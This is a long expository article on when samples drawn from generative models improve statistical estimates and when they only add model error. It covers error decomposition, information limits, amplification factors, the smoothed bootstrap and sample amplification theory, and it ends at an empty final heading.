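# Synthetic data from generative models: when generated samples improve a statistical estimate and when they only add the model's error

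## What a generated sample adds to an estimate

Synthetic data are artificial observations that a computer draws from a statistical model of real ones. *Debiasing Synthetic Data Generated by Deep Generative Models* (Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to the statistician Donald Rubin, who proposed it in 1993 as a way to share information about people without sharing their records. Deep neural networks have since made it possible to imitate very complicated data, and researchers now also use them to try to enlarge small datasets. Physicists train a network on a limited number of computationally demanding simulations of particle collisions and generate the rest with the network. Computational chemists do much the same with molecular simulations. Both groups assume that an estimate computed from generated observations can be closer to the truth than one computed from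 the data used to train the model.

Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2021), in *GANplifying Event Samples*, tested that assumption on a small scale. They drew 100 numbers from a distribution with two humps, trained a generative network on them and then drew thousands of new numbers from the network. Because they had chosen the distribution, they could measure how far each dataset was from it. A set of 10,000 generated numbers described its shape about as well as 150 to 500 real draws would have, depending on how finely they divided the axis. Generating more numbers stopped improving the description somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000.

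The larger set gave a better estimate than the 100 measurements, but a much worse one than 10,000 real measurements would give. For some other quantities, including the plain average, adding generated samples may not improve the estimate at all.

### Estimates and their errors

Throughout, n is the number of real observations, on which the model is trained, and N is the number of generated ones.

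An estimator is a rule for using a dataset to approximate an unknown quantity. For instance, the average age of 100 sampled patients is an estimator of the average age of all patients. Another 100 patients would give a slightly different estimate. Over many repetitions of the study, the estimator's bias is the difference between the average of the estimates and the true value. Its variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it is measured in years, like the estimates.

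An estimator's mean squared error is the average squared distance between its estimates and the true value. It equals the variance plus the square of the bias, so a slightly biased estimator can have a lower mean squared error than an unbiased one if its estimates vary much less.

The standard error of the average of n independent observations is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single observation. Cutting the uncertainty tenfold therefore takes a hundred times as much data, as Huang, Harris and colleagues (2026) note in *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models*. This makes generated observations attractive, because they are easy to produce.

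Often the goal is to estimate a whole distribution. Its density is a curve whose area over any interval gives the probability that an observation falls there. The simplest estimate of a density is a histogram, which divides the axis into bins and shows the share of observations in each. With little data, the counts vary widely by chance. A bin expected to hold 10 out of 100 observations will commonly hold 7 or 13.

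### What a generative model does

A generative model fits a distribution to the real data and then draws from it. In the simplest version, a researcher computes the average and standard deviation of the n observations and draws new values from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with those two settings. Modern networks do the same without a stated formula for the distribution. According to *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka, 2026), most of them start from random noise, and training adjusts a transformation until the transformed noise follows the distribution of the data. The transformation then stays fixed, and each new batch of noise yields a new batch of generated data without any new observations. Huang and colleagues compare generating data to enlarging a photograph, which adds pixels but no resolution. The comparison is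 fair in that generating data adds no information, although their own generated data gave better estimates than the training data did.

### The three parts of the error

Write T for the true value of some quantity and S for the estimate of it from N generated observations. Between the two sits F, the value in the fitted model itself, which S would approach if N grew without limit. Then

S − T = (S − F) + (F − T).

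Decruyenaere and colleagues start their derivation from this line. The line only subtracts F and adds it back, so it holds for any model and any statistic. An estimate S from N generated values is therefore the fitted model's value F plus *generation noise*, S − F, which arises because N is finite. The remaining term, F − T, is the *model error*, and generating more values does not change it.

Model error has two sources. If the 100 sampled patients happen to be a year older, on average, than patients in general, a model fitted to them will put the average age a year too high. This is *inherited error*, and a larger real sample would shrink it. *Model bias* is the error that would remain even with unlimited real data. For example, the two-humped distribution of Butter and colleagues has humps at −4 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. A single normal distribution fitted to a million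 draws from it peaks at zero, between the humps. About 19 percent of the generated values will then fall within one unit of zero, compared with roughly 0.1 percent of real ones. The fitted model still gets the average right, because a model can be badly biased for one quantity and accurate for another.

| Part of the error | Where it comes from | What shrinks it |
|---|---|---|
| Generation noise | A finite number of generated observations | Larger N |
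| Inherited error | A finite number of real observations in training | Larger n |
| Model bias | A model that cannot represent the truth, or poor training | A better model or better training |

Model bias in neural networks takes some recognisable forms. Diefenbacher and colleagues note that flow-based models, which smoothly transform a simple distribution into a complicated one, blur sharp edges and place values in regions that should be empty. Generative adversarial networks, the type that Butter and colleagues used, are prone to "mode collapse", in which the output covers only some of the distribution's peaks.

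Huang and colleagues split the mean squared error exactly into a sampling term, a training term and a squared bias. The sampling term is the generation noise, which for an average falls in proportion to 1/N. The training term is the variation among models fitted to different real samples or from different random starts. The bias term combines two errors that the table lists separately. One is the consistent error that a small training sample can cause in fitted models, which counts as inherited error because it shrinks toward zero as n grows. The other is model bias, which remains however large n gets.

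They also trained a diffusion model, which turns noise into data in many small steps, on 0.1 nanoseconds of a molecular simulation. The error of the generated data fell until they had generated about 4 nanoseconds' worth, then levelled off at the error that 0.25 to 0.50 nanoseconds of real simulation would give. That range comes from four models trained on the same 0.1 nanoseconds with different random starts. It reflects randomness in training, and we can infer little from it about how the remaining error would change with a different 0.1 nanoseconds.

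*Synthetic Data for Portfolios* (2025), a paper on financial data, warns that generating too many observations moves estimates away from their true values. The identity suggests a milder reading. As N grows, the estimate settles on F, which is generally wrong. But for an average, estimates from smaller generated samples scatter around the same wrong value, so their expected squared error is larger. The extra observations remove visible scatter that might have made the analyst cautious.

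### The mean of a normal distribution

Suppose patients' ages follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ of 10 years, as in a simulation by Decruyenaere and colleagues. A researcher averages n real ages, fits a normal distribution centred on that average, draws N ages from it and averages those.

The real average misses the true mean with variance σ²/n. Once the researcher has fitted the model, the generated average scatters around the real average with variance σ²/N. The draws take no account of which way the real average missed, so the two variances add:

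variance of the generated average = σ²/n + σ²/N = σ²(1/n + 1/N).

The first term is inherited error and the second is generation noise. Model bias is zero here, because the true distribution really is normal. (The formula still holds if the researcher has to estimate σ as well, provided the usual unbiased estimate of the variance goes into the model.)

With 100 real ages, the standard error of the average is 1 year. Averaging 100 generated ages instead gives a standard error of 1.41 years. With 1,000 generated ages it is 1.05 years, and with 10,000 it is 1.005. As the number of generated ages grows without limit, the standard error approaches 1 year, the same as for the real average. Applying the textbook formula σ/√N to the 10,000 generated ages as though they were real gives 0.1 year, which makes confidence intervals about ten times too narrow.

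*A simplified approach to generating synthetic data for disclosure control* (2014) derives variance estimators for this kind of problem that an analyst can compute from a single generated dataset. Its formulas also cover a common variant. Some data providers draw the model's parameters at random from the range that the real data leave plausible, instead of fixing them at their best-fitting values, and then draw the observations. The extra random draw adds noise. When N equals n, the variance of the estimate is three times that of the real-data estimate, compared with twice under the plain method.

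Statisticians have long known the basic result from the bootstrap, which draws repeated samples from an estimate of the population to judge how accurate a statistic is. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) cautions that these samples centre on the observed average, not the true one, so drawing more of them cannot improve the estimate of the true average. *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi, 2026) treats the bootstrap as a special case of a general rule that generated data add no information about the underlying parameter beyond what the real sample contains.

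Getting an error below σ²/n therefore requires a model that adds information beyond the data. A fitted normal adds nothing useful for estimating the mean of a normal distribution. But even a weak assumption such as smoothness can help when estimating the height of a density in a narrow bin, which is why Butter and colleagues saw a gain.

Deep networks can also produce much larger errors than the formula predicts. Decruyenaere and colleagues trained two networks for tabular data, CTGAN and TVAE, on samples of 50 to 5,000 simulated patients. They repeated this 250 times at each sample size, always generating as many patients as they had trained on. Under the formula, a hundredfold increase in sample size should cut the standard error of the average age tenfold. On their fitted trend, TVAE's standard error fell by a factor of about 2.6 and CTGAN's hardly fell at all. The estimates centred on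 the true mean across the repetitions, but those from individual networks fell too far above or below it. The table had only four variables, and the researchers say that deep networks may suit such simple data poorly. Still, the results show that inherited error can exceed σ²/n, and that it can shrink so slowly with n that it is hard to tell from model bias in practice.

### Three situations of use

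What an analyst can do about these errors depends on which data they have. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin, 2026) includes this "access pattern" in its classification of the uses of synthetic data. Three access patterns matter for estimation.

**Generated data only.** A hospital or a statistical office keeps the real records and releases generated ones. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the 2020 United States census, for which the Census Bureau published privacy-protected statistics as synthetic individual records. An outside analyst cannot compare F with the real data and may not even know n, which the formula above requires. *GLM Inference with AI-Generated Synthetic Data Using Misspecified Linear Regression* (2025) considers an analyst who has neither the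 original sample nor the model but has certain summary statistics of the real data. It uses these statistics to account for the variability of the original sample, separately from the noise of a finite generated one. The test by Butter and colleagues has the same form, since it compares generated data alone with real data alone.

**Real and generated data together.** Here the analyst adds the N generated observations to the n real ones. Kulynych and colleagues distinguish two reasons for doing so, to train a better predictive model and to reduce the variance of a statistical estimate. For the second purpose, the combined estimate should be compared with the estimate from the real data alone, which the analyst can already compute. In the example of the ages, the generated average is the real average plus noise, so giving it any weight makes the combined estimate worse. The analyst can also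 use the real data to check the model and correct it.

**Several generated datasets.** Providers who release data for privacy reasons often publish several versions so that users can estimate the model's uncertainty from the differences between them. If all M versions come from one fitted model, they amount to a single dataset M times as large, and the variance in the example becomes σ²(1/n + 1/(MN)). Räisä and Honkela (2024), in *A Bias-Variance Decomposition for Ensembles over Multiple Synthetic Datasets*, analyzed the error of predictions averaged over M datasets when each dataset instead comes from a generator with its own randomly drawn parameters. Averaging reduces two variance terms in proportion to 1/M: the variance from drawing a finite dataset from each generator, and the variance from differences between generators fitted to the same real data. It does not reduce the variance from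 the real sample or the biases.

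## Where a gain in accuracy can come from

Butter and colleagues found that generated samples could describe a distribution more accurately than the real samples used to train the network. The argument from information theory against such a gain is valid, but it rules out less than it first appears to.

### The argument against any gain

The argument starts from the premise that generated data depend on the true distribution only through the real data, since neither training nor generation uses any further information about it.

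A second premise is that processing data cannot add information about their source. Write θ for the unknown truth, X for the real data and S for the generated data. The data-processing inequality is the theorem that, whenever S depends on θ only through X,

I(θ; S) ≤ I(θ; X),

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) uses the term "information-closed" for a procedure that meets this condition. Random choices during training and generation do not loosen the limit, because random numbers that are unrelated to the truth carry no information about it.

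Dale and colleagues prove a related result for an analyst who holds both X and S. The probability of seeing both is the probability of X given θ multiplied by the probability of S given X, and only the first factor depends on θ. Adding S therefore multiplies the likelihood of every candidate θ by the same number, which leaves their relative likelihoods unchanged. On its own, S can contain much less information about θ than X does. It contains none if the generator draws from the same standard normal distribution whatever its training data.

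Huang and colleagues' proof uses Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of the data changes with the parameter. Under standard conditions, no unbiased estimator can have a variance below one divided by the Fisher information, a limit called the Cramér–Rao bound. In the example of the patients' ages, each age carries 1/σ² = 0.01 units of information about the mean. A hundred ages carry 1 unit, so no unbiased estimator can have a standard error below 1 year. They show that adding generated observations, however many, does not lower this limit.

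The same conclusion follows without any measure of information. *Uncertainties associated with GAN-generated datasets in high energy physics* (2020) points out that training a network on real data, sampling from it and analysing the samples is itself a way of analysing the real data. By definition, the best analysis of the real data does at least as well.

### The usual analysis and the best one

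Reported gains from generated data are usually gains over an analysis simpler than the best possible one, such as a histogram of the real data. The argument does not rule out such gains.

A classifier that does not make the best possible use of the real data might do better when trained on data generated from them. *Generating Synthetic Genotypes using Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that this cannot happen because the generator adds a layer of approximation, but the added approximation does not rule out a gain for such a classifier.

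*Forecasting Generative Amplification* (Bahl, Diefenbacher et al., 2026) gives an example simple enough to calculate by hand. The true distribution is a normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An analyst with n = 1,000 real observations wants to estimate the probability p that a value falls between 0 and 0.5. The true value of p is 0.191.

The usual estimate is the share of observations that fall in the interval. Its variance is p(1 − p)/n. Since p(1 − p) = 0.155, the standard error is 0.0124.

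The generative model is a normal distribution with its standard deviation fixed at 1 and its mean fitted to the data. The fitted mean has a standard error of 1/√n, or 0.032, around the true mean of zero. If the fitted mean is too high by a small amount d, the interval gains about 0.399d of probability at its left edge, where the curve's height is 0.399, and loses about 0.352d at its right edge, where the height is 0.352. The estimated probability therefore rises by only about 0.047d. With an unlimited generated sample, the variance of the estimate is about 0.047²/n = 0.0022/n, which gives a standard error of 0.0015.

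The ratio of the two variances is the amplification factor G, the number of real observations that would match an unlimited generated sample, divided by n:

G = 0.155 / 0.0022 ≈ 70.

For this one question, 1,000 real observations and a fitted model give as accurate an estimate as a count over 70,000 real ones. Bahl and colleagues simulated the procedure 50 times and found that the results agreed well with the formula.

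The factor G depends heavily on the quantity being estimated. For the probability that a value is above zero, probability crosses only one edge, so no change at a second edge offsets it. The change is d/√(2π), which gives G = 0.25 × 2π = π/2, or about 1.57. For the mean, as in the example of the ages, G is 1.

| Quantity | Usual estimate | Its variance × n | Variance from the fitted model × n | G |
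|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of [0, 0.5] | Share of observations | 0.155 | 0.0022 | 70 |
| Probability above zero | Share of observations | 0.25 | 0.159 | 1.57 |
| Median | Middle observation | 1.57 | 1 | 1.57 |
| Mean | Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The mean and median of a normal distribution are equal, so the generated data estimate both equally well. G is higher for the median only because the median of the real data is a less precise estimate than their average. G can also be much larger, exceeding 5,000 for the interval from −0.25 to 0.25, which is centred on the true mean, because the two flows cancel almost perfectly there. A high G can therefore reflect an imprecise baseline or a lucky choice of interval as much as a good generator.

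The gain in accuracy comes from fitting the model, and the analyst does not need generated data to get it. Given the fitted mean, the analyst can look up the probability of the interval in a table of the normal distribution. The share of generated samples that fall in the interval converges to that same value. Generating samples is useful when the model is a neural network, because then there is no table to consult.

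Generated data can improve an estimate without adding bias, although Huang and colleagues conclude from the Cramér–Rao bound that any benefit must come from bias. They argue that the network makes the estimate less variable but adds a small systematic error, as other smoothing methods do, which is plausible for their own diffusion model. In the interval example, the analyst can remove the bias by generating with a variance of 1 − 1/n instead of 1. The fitted mean has a variance of 1/n, which makes up the difference, so over repeated studies the generated values follow the true distribution exactly. G is still about 70. An unbiased improvement is possible here because the share of observations in the interval has a variance far above the Cramér–Rao bound for normal distributions with a known standard deviation. Where the usual estimate already reaches the bound, as the average does for the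 mean, only a biased estimator can do better.

### What the model assumes

The factor of 70 depends on the analyst knowing in advance that the distribution is normal and that its standard deviation is exactly 1. If the analyst has to estimate the standard deviation from the same 1,000 observations, G falls to about 9. An analyst who assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution can only resample the same real observations, as the bootstrap does, and G is then 1.

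A model's inductive bias is the set of assumptions built into it. These assumptions need not come from the data, so the data-processing inequality does not limit how much they can contribute. They can be as specific as a formula or as loose as a preference for smooth curves.

Diefenbacher and colleagues illustrate this with ten data points drawn from a parabola. An analyst who wants the position of the minimum could take the lowest of the ten points. Fitting a parabola to the points and calculating its minimum gives a much better estimate, because the fit uses all ten points and the knowledge that they lie on a parabola.

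They would expect no improvement if the analyst first trained a generative model on the ten points and then fitted the parabola to generated points instead of the original ten, because the parabola already supplies a stronger assumption than the network could. By the same reasoning, they write, a perfect method for analysing physics data could make generated data obsolete. Physicists do not have such a method, and a network trained on simulated collisions is at present a practical way to bring in an assumption that nobody can write down as a formula.

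Dale and colleagues reach a similar view from statistics. In a classical model, the analyst writes prior knowledge directly into the equations. Someone training a large network as a black box often cannot do this, but can add artificial examples that contain the knowledge. For instance, the analyst can add rotated copies of images to teach a network that turning an object does not change what it is. The copies contain no new observations, but they make the network less likely to learn accidental features of the sample, such as the sky always being at the top.

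An ordinary generative network has a much weaker inductive bias than a parabola. Diefenbacher and colleagues describe it as close to a smoothness constraint. Researchers can strengthen it by building known facts into the network. Bahl and colleagues compared a standard network with two that respect Lorentz symmetry, the principle that the laws of physics are the same for observers moving at different constant velocities. They trained all three on about 500,000 simulated collisions that each produced a pair of top quarks. In a test sensitive to discrepancies in any part of the data, the symmetry raised G roughly tenfold, from 0.01 for the standard network to about 0.1 for the other two, but none of the networks matched its training data. For a narrow range of high-energy collisions with four additional jets (sprays of particles), they estimated a G of around 10 for the symmetric networks and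 a smaller value, still above 1, for the standard one.

An assumption helps only if it is true or nearly true. Diefenbacher and colleagues therefore accept generated data in well-understood settings such as simulation, but reject them for enlarging a set of experimental measurements. Real measurements may contain a narrow feature that nobody expected, and a network built on an assumption of smoothness will not generate it.

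### Smoothing the bootstrap

Statisticians studied a simpler form of this question well before deep generative networks existed. In 1979 Bradley Efron suggested a smoothed bootstrap, which picks a real observation at random and adds a small random error to it. This is a generative model that assumes little more than smoothness. Its only setting is the bandwidth h, the standard deviation of the added error.

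Silverman and Young, in *The bootstrap*, worked out when smoothing lowers the error of an estimate. Suppose that the analyst wants the average of some function a(x) over the true distribution. Smoothing replaces the value of a at each observation by its average over the neighbourhood of that observation, which is approximately a(x) + ½h²a″(x), where a″ is the second derivative of a and measures how the function curves. De Angelis and Young (1992), in *Smoothing the Bootstrap*, give the resulting mean squared error in one dimension. For errors scaled in this way and a small h, it is approximately

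C₀/n + C₁h²/n + C₂h⁴.

Here C₀ is the variance of a(X), and C₀/n is the error without smoothing. C₁ is the covariance of a(X) and a″(X). C₂ is a quarter of the squared average of a″(X), and C₂h⁴ is the squared bias from smoothing.

Some amount of smoothing helps whenever C₁ is negative, which happens when the function a tends to curve downward where it is high and upward where it is low. Averaging over neighbourhoods then lowers the peaks and raises the troughs, so the estimate depends less on where the observations fell. This benefit grows as h² and the error from bias as h⁴, so the benefit is larger when h is small.

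The condition depends on the true distribution, which the analyst does not know. De Angelis and Young take a(x) = x⁴ − 7x² as an example. C₁ is negative for a standard normal distribution and positive for an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the same smoothing improves the estimate in one case and worsens it in the other.

Even where smoothing helps, it often helps very little. The best bandwidth, given by h² = −C₁/(2C₂n), lowers the mean squared error by C₁²/(4C₂n²). This reduction shrinks as 1/n², while the error shrinks only as 1/n. In the example with normal data, C₀ is 26, C₁ is −24 and C₂ is 1, so with 1,000 observations the best bandwidth lowers the mean squared error by about 0.5%.

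Gains are larger for quantities that depend on a small part of the distribution. For example, the variance of a sample quantile such as the median depends on the height of the density near that quantile. De Angelis and Young report that the relative error of the bootstrap estimate of this variance falls in proportion to n^(−1/4) without smoothing and n^(−2/5) with it, if the true density is smooth enough. They add that analysts usually cannot check this smoothness condition in practice.

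The same smoothed generator can improve one estimate and worsen another. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 observations from a standard normal distribution and sets h to 0.27, close to the best value for estimating the density as a whole. G is about 5 for the average height of the density in a narrow window around zero (weighted by a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05), 1 for the mean of the distribution, and about 0.3 for its variance. The generated data are considerably worse than the real data for estimating the variance because the added errors inflate it by h², or 0.07, whereas the standard error of the estimate from the real data is only 0.045.

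Silverman and Young also analyse a version that shrinks the smoothed values slightly so that their variance matches that of the data. This corrects the variance but not every other quantity. The best bandwidth for estimating a whole density shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/5), while the best one for estimating a typical average shrinks much faster, in proportion to n^(−1/2). A generator tuned to reproduce the shape of a distribution will therefore usually be too smooth for estimating averages.

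### Data from outside

So far the generative model has learned only from the analyst's own n observations, but many generators now in use were first trained on other data. An image generator may have been trained on billions of pictures before a hospital or laboratory adapts it to a few hundred of its own. The generated data then depend on the truth through other people's observations too, so the analyst's own data no longer limit the accuracy. *Generating Synthetic Genotypes using Diffusion Models* does not apply its upper bound in this case. Other outside sources have the same effect, such as a person who judges the generated examples or a program that checks whether they are correct.

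This is a real gain in information, because a pretrained generator passes on some of what its training data contained, as a colleague's dataset would. Dale and colleagues describe two difficulties in working out how much. Analysts need to know how many relevant observations the generator was trained on, because generated rows can far outnumber the real ones behind them. They also need to know whether those observations overlap with the data they already have. A hospital that requests generated records from a shared repository may receive records derived partly from its own patients, and would then count those patients twice.

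The natural benchmark for a pretrained generator is its own training data. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, made this comparison for Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of two billion captioned images. Earlier work had found that a model trained on generated images chosen for a task could outperform one trained on all of LAION-2B. Those images were both generated and chosen for the task, so either difference could explain the result. Geng and colleagues separated the two by searching LAION-2B for real images suited to the same task.

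The study compared generated images with real ones from LAION-2B as further training data for CLIP, a model that relates images to text. On a benchmark that asks for the exact type of an aircraft, a simple classifier built on CLIP's output was right 64.9 percent of the time before the extra training. Training on 139,000 generated images raised this to 68.7 percent, while training on the same number of real images instead raised it to 82.7 percent. It took 500,000 generated images to match 15,000 real ones. On all five image-recognition tasks in the study, real images did at least as well as generated ones. Adding generated images to the full set of real aircraft images lowered accuracy.

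Part of the reason was model bias. The generated aircraft often had the wrong number of engines or wheel arrangement, details that distinguish one type from another. To test how much the content mattered, Geng and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to add its typical blurs and distortions to the real images while leaving the aircraft recognisable. Training on these images gave lower accuracy than training on the originals, but clearly higher accuracy than training on fully generated ones.

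The version of CLIP in the experiment had already trained on LAION-2B, so the real aircraft images were not new to it. Training it further on those images still raised its accuracy by almost 18 percentage points, because the first round of training had left much of the information in the collection unused. The interval example showed the same room for improvement on a small scale. Here, selecting the right real images made better use of it than generating synthetic ones did.

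The study measured classification accuracy and did not estimate any statistical quantity. It tested only versions of Stable Diffusion, the one modern text-to-image generator whose training data were public at the time. Accuracy on the aircraft task was still rising at 500,000 generated images, so a much larger set might have narrowed the gap further. Geng and colleagues point out that many analysts cannot search a generator's training data, because the data are private or the owner keeps them secret. For these analysts, the 3.8 percentage points from generated images may be the only part of the benefit they can get.

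## Producing a larger sample that passes for real

The comparisons so far have judged generated data on one task at a time, such as estimating a probability or recognising aircraft. A stricter standard is that no test can distinguish the enlarged dataset from a real one of the same size. In *Sample Amplification*, Axelrod, Garg and colleagues (2019) studied when an algorithm can meet this standard. They found that an algorithm can sometimes do so even with far too few observations to learn the distribution, but it can usually add only a few points.

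### The amplifier and the verifier

An amplifier takes n real observations and returns a larger set of size m. It may keep, change or discard the originals. Its success depends on the total variation distance between the distribution of the sets it returns and the distribution of m real draws. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap.

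Axelrod and colleagues require a distance of at most 1/3 for every distribution in a stated class, such as all normal distributions with a given covariance. If a coin toss decides whether a tester receives a real set or an amplified one, then at a distance of 1/3 no test can identify the set correctly more than two thirds of the time.

They also describe the problem as a game. The amplifier's opponent, the verifier, knows the true distribution exactly and has unlimited computing power, but never sees the n originals. The verifier must accept real sets of m observations at least three quarters of the time. The amplifier wins if every such verifier accepts the amplifier's sets at least two thirds of the time. The two definitions agree except for the exact constants. Both are much stricter than requiring a high amplification factor G, which concerns the error of a single estimate.

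When the distance is small, any later analysis performs almost as well on amplified datasets as on real ones. If a confidence interval contains the true value in 95 percent of real datasets of size m, it does so in at least 85 percent of amplified ones when the distance is 0.1. At a distance of 1/3, the guarantee drops to about 62 percent.

### A biased coin

Suppose the real data are 100 tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. The amplifier computes the share of heads, simulates ten more tosses with that share as the bias, and shuffles all 110 results. After shuffling, only the total number of heads can help distinguish the amplified set from 110 real tosses. If the coin is fair, 110 real tosses have 55 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 5.2. The amplified set has the same average but a standard deviation of 5.7, because any excess of heads in the first 100 tosses carries over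 into the extra ten. The total variation distance between the two distributions of head counts is about 0.04, so even the best test is right only about 52 percent of the time.

The extra tosses add no information about the bias. The enlarged set passes for real because the number of heads varies so much by chance that a slightly wider spread is hard to notice in a single dataset. With one extra toss, the distance is of order 1/n, although the amplifier's estimate of the bias has an error of order 1/√n.

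A much larger set would fail. In 10,000 real tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads falls within 0.01 of one half about 95 percent of the time, so a verifier can reject any set outside that range. The amplifier estimates the bias from only 100 tosses, with a standard error of 0.05, so its set will usually fall outside the range. More generally, if an amplifier could multiply n by an ever larger factor, an analyst could use its output to estimate the bias more accurately than n tosses allow, which the data-processing argument rules out. The number of extra tosses can therefore be at most a constant multiple of n.

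### Copying categories

When observations fall into k categories with unknown probabilities, learning the distribution takes a number of observations proportional to k. Axelrod and colleagues proved that an amplifier can add about n/√k points to n observations, and that no amplifier can add more than a constant multiple of this. Adding one point therefore takes about √k observations. With 10,000 categories, that is hundreds of observations, compared with tens of thousands to learn the distribution.

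The method essentially copies randomly chosen observations and shuffles the copies in with the originals. The version used in the proof estimates the frequencies from one part of the data and mixes the new points into another. The method works because of the birthday paradox. Among 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs.

Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely categories and the amplifier does not know which they are, so it can only add copies of observations it has seen. With 20 observations, a copy would almost certainly reveal that the sample was amplified, because 21 real draws contain a repeat only about 2 percent of the time. But 500 observations form about 125,000 pairs, so real data contain about 12 matching pairs. The standard deviation is 3.5, so one more match is hard to notice. Feldman, Kale and colleagues (2026) proved in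 *Data-Dependent Probability Estimation via Sample Amplification* that adding one copy and shuffling gives a distance of at most √k/n, which is 0.2 here.

Nearly every additional real draw would bring a new category, so a sample extended with copies has fewer distinct categories than a real sample of the same size. A verifier who counts the categories will notice the shortfall once it exceeds the normal variation in that count, which is proportional to n/√k.

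No method does better than copying on the hardest distributions, but other methods can do better on easier ones. Axelrod and colleagues describe a case in which one value is common and every other value occurs only once. Copying a rare value would reveal that the sample had been enlarged, so the amplifier should copy only the common one.

### Shifting the points of a normal distribution

Copying observations fails for continuous measurements because they almost never repeat exactly. Suppose each observation consists of d independent measurements, normally distributed with variance 1 and unknown means. Learning this distribution also takes a number of observations proportional to d, but Axelrod and colleagues proved that a sample of n observations can be enlarged by about n/√d points that pass for real.

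The obvious method is to fit a normal distribution and replace the real data with draws from it. In many dimensions this fails even if the model has the right form and the new set is no larger than the old one. As with the patients' ages, generating n values from a model fitted to n values doubles the variance of their average. A verifier would have trouble noticing this in one dimension. With d = 100, the squared distance between the average of n real observations and the true mean is about 100/n, with a standard deviation of 14/n. For the generated observations it is about 200/n, so a verifier can easily recognise them as generated.

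Keeping the originals and adding a point also fails if n is well below d/log d, however the amplifier chooses the point. The average of the originals differs from the true mean in some direction, and a real new observation would tend to lie on the true mean's side of that average. The amplifier does not know which side that is, but the verifier does and can check each point for this tendency.

Axelrod and colleagues solve the problem by moving the original points. To add one point, the amplifier draws random noise ε, places the new point at the average of the n originals plus ε, and subtracts ε/n from each original. Without the subtraction, the new point would be correlated with every original, because each original contributes to the average. The subtraction cancels that correlation exactly. It also gives the n + 1 points the same average as the original n, so the larger sample estimates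 the mean exactly as well as the smaller one.

Axelrod, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *On the Statistical Complexity of Sample Amplification*, give a simpler procedure and prove that it is the best possible. The amplifier draws m fresh values from a normal distribution and shifts them all by the same amount, so that their average matches that of the n real observations. The result can be detected only because its average is as inaccurate as an average of n observations, not m. With d = 100, this allows about 13 percent more points at a distance of 1/3, or 130 extra points for 1,000 observations.

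The same procedure can turn 10 observations into 11 at a distance of about 0.26. A normal distribution fitted to those 10 observations is typically about 0.89 from the true distribution, so a single draw from it is easy to tell from a real observation. Producing an eleventh point that is hard to tell from the others is therefore much easier than learning the distribution.

### Keeping the training data hidden

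All of these results require that the verifier does not see the n original samples. Axelrod and colleagues note that if it does, amplification becomes equivalent to learning the distribution.

The reason is that the definition averages over all the training sets the amplifier might have received. On that average, a copy of a randomly chosen original is a draw from the true distribution, and a verifier can detect it only by its relation to the other points. A verifier who holds the training set, however, would recognize the copy as one of n known values. Even returning the originals unchanged, which passes perfectly under the definition when m equals n, would fail against this verifier. To pass, the amplifier would have to produce points that follow the true distribution regardless of which originals it received, which requires having learned the distribution.

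Feldman and colleagues make the same point about a single added copy. After shuffling, the last point behaves like a fresh observation relative to the other n points, but not relative to the original sample. Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the total probability of the categories missing from the sample. Every amplified point copies a point in the sample, so using these points as fresh data gives an estimate of zero, even if most of the probability lies in the missing categories.

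People who check whether an image generator merely reproduces its training pictures apply the stricter standard. Training a classifier on a mixture of real and generated pictures is closer to the original game, because the learning algorithm does not necessarily distinguish real pictures from generated ones. Axelrod and colleagues left open how much an amplifier can achieve when the verifier sees only part of the training data, which they consider the most relevant case in practice.

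### Other distributions

The 2024 paper extends the results to many other distributions. Its main method uses a sufficient statistic, a summary that contains all of the sample's information about the unknown parameters, such as the average in the normal example. The amplifier adjusts this summary if necessary and generates a complete new dataset that matches it. When no useful summary exists, the amplifier can fit the distribution, draw extra points and shuffle them with the originals. If the measurements are independent, shuffling each one separately works better and breaks up the original observations.

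| Distribution | Extra points possible, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| k categories | n/√k |
| Normal in d dimensions, unknown mean | n/√d |
| The same, with only s nonzero entries in the mean | n/√(s log d) |
| Normal in d dimensions, unknown mean and covariance | n/d |
| d independent exponential, Poisson or uniform variables | n/√d |

For essentially every distribution with d independent components, no method can add more than a constant multiple of n/√d samples. Axelrod and colleagues acknowledge that these increases are small, even when n is large enough to learn the distribution well. They suggest that larger increases may be possible if the data only need to pass certain tests, such as the algorithms that will use them.

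For some distributions, amplification is as hard as learning. *Cloning is as Hard as Learning for Stabilizer States* (Bansal, Caro and Mahajan, 2026) proves this for parity functions. Each observation is a random string of b bits with a label that shows whether the number of ones in certain hidden positions is odd or even. Identifying the positions takes b independent observations, meaning none follows from the others. A set of b random strings is independent about 29 percent of the time. In those cases, an amplifier with only b − 1 observations would have to guess the last label and would be wrong half the time, so the distance is at least 0.14. This rules out amplification to a distance below 0.14, but not to the 1/3 in the original definition.

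The limits so far concern the number of observations, but computing time can also be an obstacle. Risteski and Vuong (2026) construct distributions where it is, in *A computational phase transition for learning-to-sample from Ising models*. An Ising model describes many two-valued variables that influence one another. In these distributions, the plausible configurations encode messages with valid digital signatures, so producing a new one amounts to forging a signature. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can do this, even if it has the model's parameters and many examples. An efficient algorithm's output will almost always either match a training example after a simple transformation or be extremely improbable under the true distribution.

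### Better estimates from amplified samples

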